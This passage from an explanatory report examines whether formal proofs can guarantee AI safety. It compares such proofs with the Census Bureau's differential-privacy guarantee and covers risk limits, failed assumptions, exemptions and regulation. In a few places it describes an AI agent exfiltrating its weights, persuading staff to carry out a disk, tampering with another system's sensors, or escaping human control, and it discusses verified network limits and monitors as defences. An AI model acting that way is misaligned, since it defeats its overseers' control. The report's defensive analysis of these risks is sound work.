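With VaultGemma's values, a person whose data appears in five sequences has an ε of 10 and a δ of about 1.6 in a million. For a person in ten sequences, ε is 20 and δ is 7 per cent. At twelve, δ exceeds 1, so this formula guarantees nothing. The published figures cannot give better limits, though a calculation based on the actual training noise might well do so.

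The theorem also covers only what the model reveals about its training text, so it would hold even for a model that gave dangerous medical advice. Both teams succeeded by choosing a property they could define exactly, but neither property amounts to safety in general.

### Can anyone specify safety?

Critics doubt that anyone can define the property that matters most. The warehouse robot satisfies its specification even if it drops a crate on somebody's foot, because the robot itself never touched the person. A more general rule, such as "cause no harm", would need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to define and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm can become unreliable once a powerful system starts to optimise it.

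*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), as systems engineers do. A proof can answer the first question completely and still leave the second open.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are narrow. For example, designers can require a DNA synthesiser to refuse a listed sequence without having a theory of harm. They can also choose a rule stricter than safety requires, and they can sometimes define safety for a whole car even when they can't define correct pedestrian recognition for its camera software. These are good replies for particular machines, but they help less with a general-purpose assistant, because a strict enough rule might forbid most of what makes it useful.

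They also reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a specification, because developers always have to train the system towards something. This is true, but a developer who promises only to test and monitor can correct a poor specification as problems appear, while one who guarantees safety in advance needs the specification to be right from the start.

### Can the world model be accurate enough?

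*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are already accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The cyclist in the warehouse is a more realistic worry than a change in the laws physicists use. People, markets and ecosystems are much harder to model than braking distances.

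One way to cope is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most *q* of being wrong at each step, whatever has happened so far. If a verifier has proved the system safe within the model for *n* steps, then in the real world

$$\text{probability that the specification holds} \;\ge\; (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is one in a million, the guarantee is 99 per cent after 10,000 steps but 37 per cent after a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Somebody also has to estimate *q*, and an estimate based on ordinary operation may be too low for an AI system that searches for unusual ways to reach its goal.

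Another way is to assume less about people. The warehouse model included a limit on people's speed but no prediction of where they would walk, and the robot had to be safe whatever they did within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because an accurate model of human behaviour might itself amount to an AGI that nobody could interpret.

They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form no expert can audit. A model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may also be inadequate for a verifier, who has to account for everything that could go wrong.

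### Are frontier systems too large to verify?

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in February 2025. It finds that formal verification provides real guarantees but "suffers from serious scalability challenges". Verification also often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is misleading, because nobody can write them as formulas.

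The usual way to deal with the size of a neural network is to verify its output instead of the network itself. If an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, the AI's size doesn't affect the check. Ammann describes a similar method for controllers, in which one network learns a mathematical certificate that another network's behaviour stays within limits. The certificate is hard to find but much easier to check.

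This part of the objection has weakened since 2024, because AI systems can now do much more of the labour that made seL4 so expensive. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The problem of meaning is harder to overcome, because a checker can verify a program that comes with a proof but has no comparable way to approve a conversation with a distressed teenager.

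### An argument from incompleteness

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regular pattern has low complexity, while a random string's complexity is close to its length. In Hasan's argument, *x* records one situation, the AI's action in it and the safety policy, and *P*(*x*) means that the action complies with the policy.

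Hasan's theorem concerns any formal system *T* that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large *n*, it shows that *T* cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \;\wedge\; K(x) > n$$

Suppose *T* could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. Then a program could go through *T*'s proofs until it finds one for the chosen *n*, and print the *x* in it. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes few bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and *n* is a million, the whole program needs little more than 10,000 bits. But it prints a string that, according to the proof, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

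Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity, but that does not follow. The theorem rules out proving both that an action complies and that its record is complex, and a verifier only needs to prove that the action complies. If the policy is that a robot's speed stays below 2 metres a second, a verifier can read the speed from the record and compare it with the limit, however random the rest of the record is.

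Hasan's own remedy is for AI systems to attach a proof of compliance to each action, much as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend. If the theorem prevented a formal system from proving *P*(*x*) for complex cases, it would rule out those proofs too.

Gödel showed in 1931 that rich enough formal systems leave some truths unproved. Some safety policies therefore probably allow actions that a given formal system cannot prove compliant. A sound verifier would reject those actions even though they are safe. That could make an AI system less useful, but it would not let a dangerous action through.

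### Verifying what surrounds the model

*The Singapore Consensus* finds that the present science of trustworthy AI does not fully cover all risks, and it lists numerical risk assessment among the important open problems. Its contributors include Dalrymple and Tegmark as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its definition of verification allows qualitative justifications, so developers can verify a system in this sense without a proof or a number.

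*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more manageable target, the computers and networks that AI systems run on. The experts consulted for the paper ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the field's priorities. A company could prove, for example, that agent A can communicate with agent B but not with agent C, or that no agent can send more than a set amount of data out of the building. If a model's parameters take up a terabyte and the verified limit is a gigabyte a day, copying the model out through that network would take 1,000 days.

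These specifications avoid most of the trouble with defining harm, since engineers already know what it means for a file to leave a network. They also don't depend on the model being honest. Gekker and colleagues say that verification cannot remove every risk. An agent could still do damage through a permitted channel or persuade an employee to carry out a disk. Two of the companies that employed Gekker and colleagues sell related services, as the paper discloses, so independent reviewers checked it. The case for verified infrastructure still seems sound, because seL4 is already an example of it.

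### What public bodies and laboratories ask for

The public bodies that ask for proofs are mostly paying for research. ARIA makes machine-checked proofs a condition of its security grants. DARPA has invited proposals for AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, so that people can check its conclusions by proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

Legislators and companies have turned to the other kinds of assurance. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI, California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors, and OpenAI's statement of September 2026 deals with safety cases for training. A safety case or an audit may draw on a proof, but neither needs one. A practical reason to prefer a broader argument for training is that a proof about the network itself could stop applying whenever training changed its parameters, though a proof about the limits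 on the surrounding computers would still hold.

An audit is only as useful as the standard and tests it relies on. Gekker and colleagues find that regulators still lack agreed procedures for auditing AI security, and warn that companies may come to treat audits as a formality. Auditors can adapt established methods to test whether outsiders can break into a company's servers, but they don't yet have a reliable way to establish whether a model's internal behaviour matches the safety properties its developer claims for it.

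## Which census lessons apply to AI safety guarantees

Two years before the 2020 census, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question what could be learned from technical efforts to guarantee privacy, such as Apple's use of differential privacy. It was concerned with protecting personal data from attackers who use AI. Abdu and colleagues draw lessons about transparency from the Bureau's experience in a study republished on HackerNoon as *The Census Didn’t Just Get Safer—It Got More Complex*. The comparison with safety proofs that follows is this report's own reasoning.

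Like the Census Bureau, a developer who proves an AI system safe relies on a theorem to make a promise to people who can't check it, and has to choose a number, a list of exceptions and somebody to decide. The developer may therefore have the same problems as the Bureau, except where a difference between the two cases prevents them.

### A rule of one in a million

Suppose a law required every deployment of an AI system to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a year. Like ε, this number is an upper limit, and few people who read it would know what it allows.

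Take 1,000 deployments. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one harm}) \;\le\; 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Over ten years the limit is one in a hundred. With a million deployments, the sum reaches 1 in a single year, so the rule no longer limits the total.

The sum is close to the true chance of any harm if the deployments fail independently. If all 1,000 run the same model and can fail only through the same flaw, the chance of any harm stays at one in a million, but a failure affects all 1,000 at once. Either way, an average of one deployment causes harm every thousand years. The rule therefore treats occasional separate accidents and one enormous accident as equally acceptable, though most people would not.

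To keep the combined risk from a thousand deployments within one in a million, a regulator would have to hold each deployment to one in a billion and know in advance how many there would be. The Census Bureau had a similar problem with its tables and never set a limit on total privacy loss across all its 2020 products. But the Bureau controlled how many tables it published, while no single body controls the number of AI deployments, because companies add them whenever customers want them.

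The law would also need a good deal of explanation. The public would have to know at least:

- **Who might suffer the harm.** If a system has ten million users and the rule limits the chance for each user, it allows ten seriously harmed users a year on average. If it limits the chance that anybody at all comes to harm, it allows one harmful year in a million.
- **Over what period.** A chance of one in a million per conversation would allow 1,000 harms a day in a system that holds a billion conversations a day.
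- **How bad the harm is.** "Serious" could mean a broken wrist or a thousand deaths. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a better format, a societal risk curve, which sets a separate maximum frequency for each size of harm.
- **How anybody measured it.** To support the figure from experience alone, a company would need about three million deployment-years without serious harm. With 1,000 deployments, that takes 3,000 years, so the figure has to come from a mathematical model.
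- **What counts as one deployment.** A company that splits one service into 50 regional ones gets 50 times the allowance for the same product.

The Bureau never gave the public a list like this for ε, and it suffered as a result. People who took 19.61 for a measured leak thought the protection was much weaker than it was, and were frightened unnecessarily. The lesson applies to AI too, but there the misunderstanding would probably make people overconfident. People who took one in a million for the actual risk would think an AI system safer than it is, because the figure holds only while the assumptions of the proof hold. They could then rely on a system that they should watch.

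### When the assumptions fail

Philosophers have studied this problem in connection with particle accelerators. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be serious harm and *A* the event that all the assumptions of the safety proof hold. Then

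$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Since no probability is greater than 1, this gives a simple upper limit:

$$P(X) \;\le\; P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)$$

The first term on the right is the figure a proof can provide. The second is the chance that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false.

| Chance that an assumption fails | Limit on total risk if the proved risk is one in a million | Limit if the proved risk is one in a billion |
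|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,001 in a million | 10,000.001 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 in a million | 100.001 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1.001 in a million |

With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the proved figure hardly matters. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would remove less than one ten-thousandth of the total risk.

The limit covers the case where harm always follows a failed assumption, which is too pessimistic for most systems. Ord and colleagues give a milder example, in which the reported chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens in that case, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. For the AI rule, a 1 per cent chance of a false assumption and a one-in-a-thousand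 chance that harm follows would give a total of about 11 in a million.

*Probing the Improbable* also gives evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. Hospital staff make dose errors in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give, even though they know that lives depend on it. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, must come mostly from the chance that the collider's safety assessment is flawed.

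None of those examples involves a computer-checked proof, and such proofs are much more reliable. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the known bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. All of them were in the specification or in unverified parts that the proof relies on, most of them in the last step, which prints the machine's instructions. So computer checking can bring the risk of a mistake in the reasoning close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong specification or world model.

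An attacker makes that remaining risk larger. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) observes that any attack on a proven system has to contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses, and recommends that would-be attackers start there. An attacker can therefore also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look.

The Bureau depended much less on such assumptions, and this is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The probabilities in its theorem come from random numbers the Bureau drew itself, so it didn't need a world model or have to predict what attackers would do. It did have to trust its software, where a bug could have invalidated the guarantee. The version it released after a test in 2018 had 62,572 lines of Python, according to Garfinkel and Leclerc. But staff and outsiders could read every line, whereas nobody can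 inspect everyone who will ever enter a warehouse.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. They are right that a developer who only tests a system also runs the risk of relying on false assumptions, and has no list of them. Their argument supports writing the assumptions down, but not publishing the proved risk figure as the total risk.

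Adding a second, independent safety argument can reduce the second term. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But two arguments about the same robot will probably rely on the same sensors and so fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and handing control to a simpler backup when the world model turns out to be wrong. If the monitor caught 99 out of every 100 failed assumptions in time, the 1 per cent risk would fall to 100 in a million, which would be excellent but still a hundred times the proved figure. A developer with money for one more improvement should nearly always spend it on the monitor and the assumptions.

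### Exempted uses and users

A safety rule would almost certainly contain exemptions, perhaps for the armed forces, academic research or a developer's internal use. The ban on noise also has some. In July, the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, a 12-person committee that clears its releases, decided that the ban would not cover products made under contract for other agencies (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026).

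A headline safety figure leaves out exemptions, just as the census's privacy budget leaves out invariants, so a longer list of either can make the figure look better. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 deployments meet the limit of one in a million, and the other ten are exempt and each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm. The combined chance of serious harm is at most about 0.1 per cent a year for the covered deployments but about 1.1 per cent for all 1,000, and the ten exempt ones account for about nine-tenths of that. Bailie and colleagues liken comparing privacy budgets with different invariants to comparing the face values of different currencies without their exchange rates. Comparing safety figures with different exemptions has the same problem.

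An exempt AI system differs from an invariant because its actions may affect systems that the rule does cover. Publishing a state's exact population didn't weaken the noise on people's ages and races. But if an exempt AI system broke into a warehouse's network and altered the robots' sensor readings, the assumptions behind the robots' safety proof would no longer be true.

People can also seek out an exemption, which nobody could do with an invariant. If researchers were exempt from an AI rule, somebody who wanted to misuse the system would have a good reason to register as one. So the mild effects of the three invariants in 2020 are poor evidence that a few exemptions from an AI rule would be harmless.

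### Changes after the proof

The Bureau could give its noisy counts to anyone for any purpose, and the privacy guarantee would still hold whatever they computed from them. This post-processing theorem works because differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of *every* set of results. A proof about an AI model does not similarly hold for whatever people do with the model's outputs.

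A typical safety proof is about a single set, the forbidden results *B*. It establishes that

$$M(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every input } x$$

and nothing follows from this about *f*(*M*(*x*)), the result of running a later program *f* on the system's output, because *f* may turn a permitted result into a forbidden one. For example, a system might provably never print the complete recipe for a poison. It could still print the first half for one user and the second half for another, and a trivial program could join them.

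Developers also change the system itself, and then *M* is no longer the procedure in the proof. Fine-tuning, for example, trains a finished model further for a particular job, which alters its parameters. The warehouse robot from the previous section shows what happens when the program stays the same but its equipment or surroundings change. The robot moves at 2 metres a second and people move at up to 3. The robot brakes when somebody comes within 2.5 metres, which leaves half a metre to spare.

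| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The owner adds an arm that reaches 1 metre ahead | The robot can touch a person after stopping half a metre away |
| A wet floor doubles the stopping time to one second | Robot and person can cover 4 metres between them before the robot stops |
| The camera's pictures arrive a fifth of a second late | Robot and person can get 1 metre closer before the robot starts to brake |

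After each of these changes, the original proof is still correct, but the robot can hit somebody. Changes can also happen without anyone making them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that structures can weaken with use and parts can warp in the heat, and either can undermine a guarantee about how a machine behaves. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that errors in a system's observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

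Each new table the Census Bureau publishes reduces privacy, roughly as fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety. The Bureau can calculate the privacy loss in advance, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate how much a month of fine-tuning has reduced safety.

Some AI guarantees are sturdier than this, such as a verified limit on how much data can leave a building. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on how the AI system was made, so a verifier that checks every output will also check a fine-tuned model's outputs. This protects people against changes in the model, but not against changes in the environment, such as a wet floor. When an assumption often fails, researchers can also extend the proof to cover those cases. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends an older type of "shield", a component that blocks unsafe actions, so that it still works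 when observations arrive late, and tests the new version in driving simulators.

Another answer is to let guarantees expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could run for a fixed period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passes verification again. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that privacy claims name the workflow version they cover and how long they are valid. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that keep improving their world model and checking their guarantees as they work, but this is mostly a research vision so far.

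Putting an expiry date on a guarantee is honest, but renewing the guarantee is demanding for an institution. The Bureau had to defend its use of noise only once a decade, and it lost the argument. An AI developer might have to pay for a new verification after every update, and each one would give customers and managers another chance to ask for looser terms.

The accuracy lost to post-processing has a closer parallel in AI, because a proof doesn't guarantee anything outside its specification. The robot's specification doesn't require it to deliver crates. In a crowded aisle it would hardly ever move, and the staff might well disable the braking rule to get their work done.

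### Who would set the acceptable risk

One Census Bureau committee chose the balance between privacy and accuracy for the whole country, under a statute that required confidentiality. Many data users still rejected its choice. AI developers are competing private companies that answer to regulators in different countries, so their choices would start with less authority.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety specification to express risk criteria that society has set, ideally through collective deliberation, but they don't explain who would organise this. Cano Córdoba notes that people still disagree about when an AI system deserves trust, and about whose decision that should be.

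If nobody else chooses the number, companies will, as they often do for differential privacy in commercial products. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) describes people who learn that an application will add noise to data on their keystrokes and choice of animated pictures, while the application controls the parameters and how the protection works.

AI companies face competitive pressure that the Census Bureau did not. Suppose ten companies each run a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm a year, and one of them tightens its own limit to one in a million. That company bears the whole cost, but the total risk to the public falls by only about a tenth. If its customers then leave for a cheaper rival, the risk may not fall at all. The same problem can arise when there are several regulators, since a company can launch under the loosest rules and its online system can still affect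 people across borders.

Two papers give reasons to be more hopeful about cooperation between rivals. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests that rivals might find it in their interest to share risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that parties who distrust each other can check a proof for themselves, and compare this with the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible. The Bureau's experience suggests some caution. Gong calls its openness about the new system unprecedented, yet critics who could read the code still rejected the choice. A certificate can show rival governments that a system meets a specification, but they would first have to agree on the specification and the world model.

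Elected legislators should decide how much risk the public bears, engineers should decide how to stay within that limit, and regulators should test the engineers' assumptions. Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* argues for clear lines between policy and technical decisions. It warns that a policy choice can be mistaken for a technical one, and that policymakers can ask for more than a method can deliver. The Bureau's early decision to keep producing lists of individual records is a good example of the first danger, because it looked like a software decision but weakened privacy. A law requiring a proved one-in-a-million risk limit for every chatbot would be an example of the second.

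### What a law could fix

An internal policy can disappear without notice, as the Department of Commerce's ban on political interference did in August 2026. The separate federal rule against undue influence remained, and NPR traces it to a law Congress passed in 2018.

A company's safety policy is in the same position as the department's. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which match precautions to a model's capabilities, were part of what Dalrymple and colleagues describe as its voluntary commitments. A company can rewrite commitments of this kind, and its competitors need never make any. A law could bind all the companies in a country at once, and could settle several matters that an internal policy can't settle for long:

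- the acceptable risk for each kind of harm, and how much notice the public gets before anybody changes it
- the exempt uses, and who answers for the harm they do
- a duty to publish the specification and assumptions, so that outsiders can challenge them
- the changes to a system that void its certificate
- who compensates people when a system with a valid proof injures them

This last point matters more for AI than it did for the census. Somebody whose race an attacker inferred from the 2010 tables would have struggled to prove it, whereas people injured by a robot know they have a claim against somebody.

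Legislators would have to decide whether to name a method in the law. If Congress had written differential privacy into the census law, Lutnick could not have removed it by administrative order. But a law that named a method in 1970 might have kept the Bureau withholding tables as it did then. AI verification methods change every few months, so it seems better to require developers to state a limit on risk and let them choose how to defend it.

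Even then, legislators can override the law, as Congress did with census confidentiality during the Second World War.

### Failures that people notice

The politics of an AI guarantee could be different from those of the census. Census users could see the errors that noise caused, but nobody could see the disclosures it prevented. With AI, the harm that a guarantee is meant to prevent may be easier to see. After a few widely reported accidents, voters might demand proofs and accept their drawbacks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that regulators already require exceptionally rigorous certification for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. The public hasn't turned against those requirements, so anyone who predicts from the census that it will turn against AI safety proofs has to explain why AI would be different.

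That reply works for crashes and injuries, but less well for harm that nobody can trace to a particular system. If an AI medical adviser gave slightly worse advice to patients with a rare condition, few of them would find out, and the complaints would come from doctors who had to wait for a verified version. The census is probably a good guide for harm of this kind.

The errors in the census were also small and spread over the whole country, and many cancelled out when users added blocks together, which injuries would not do. The Bureau could therefore choose ε by trial and error, through six rounds of test files that harmed nobody, and raise it whenever users found the figures too inaccurate. A regulator who relaxed a safety limit after every complaint about cost would learn that the limit was too loose only when somebody got hurt.

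For the worst harms, even that lesson might come too late. Privacy losses are also irreversible, because a published table can't be taken back, but a disclosure affects the people in the table and leaves the Bureau free to do better in the next census. Some people who work on AI safety fear accidents after which nobody could try again. Ord and colleagues argue that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, while the same additional chance of a house fire does not. The first risk amounts to 1,000 deaths on average.

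*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a rule from the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which its engineers had warned about. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to justify precautions. Critics of such rules say that anyone could stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It admits that these estimates are imprecise and contested, but says an unavoidable choice has to rely on them.

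The census is little help in setting a limit for disasters on this scale. Its officials could be wrong about ε by a factor of two with little effect on the country. A regulator deciding whether an AI system could escape human control would have no such margin for error, and the chance of a false assumption would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Would an informal method have done better?

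Swapping had no proof and no published parameter, yet hardly anyone objected to it for three censuses. One could conclude that the Bureau was wrong to adopt a formal guarantee in 2020, when it could have swapped more households and said as little as before. On this view, an AI developer would do better to describe its tests in general terms than to publish a number that critics can attack.

The ban counts against this, though not decisively. The Bureau reads it as also covering swapping, the older method, which had no formal guarantee. But by then differential privacy had made adding noise to census data a political issue. If the Bureau had never adopted differential privacy, swapping might well have gone unnoticed in 2020 and still be in use.

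The Bureau's own test suggests that swapping strong enough to resist its simulated attack would have distorted county counts of children about 25 times as much as the new method did. Weaker swapping would have let attackers infer the race of millions of people. Keeping swapping to avoid controversy would also have left researchers with errors they couldn't measure or correct. Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more accurate than any other option that stopped the attack.

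Simpler methods do suit some products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was about to start adding noise to data from its surveys of companies when the order came. It turned to grouping and rounding instead and says this lets it publish more data. But Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, told Talking Points Memo that people can often reverse such methods. It is unclear how much the Census Bureau will lose by relying on them. According to attendees' notes from its August session, it will withdraw entire data sets, but Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports from the same session that no products are being discontinued.

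If the assumptions behind a formal guarantee have a 1 per cent chance of failing, telling the public that the risk is "one in a million" is misleading. A plain account of the evidence, with no figure, would be more truthful. But without a figure, nobody could add up the risk from 1,000 deployments or hold the developer to a limit. An informal safety case might not avoid criticism either. Swapping stayed uncontroversial because the Bureau kept its details secret, and a developer who openly described the weak points of an informal case would give critics just as much to object to.
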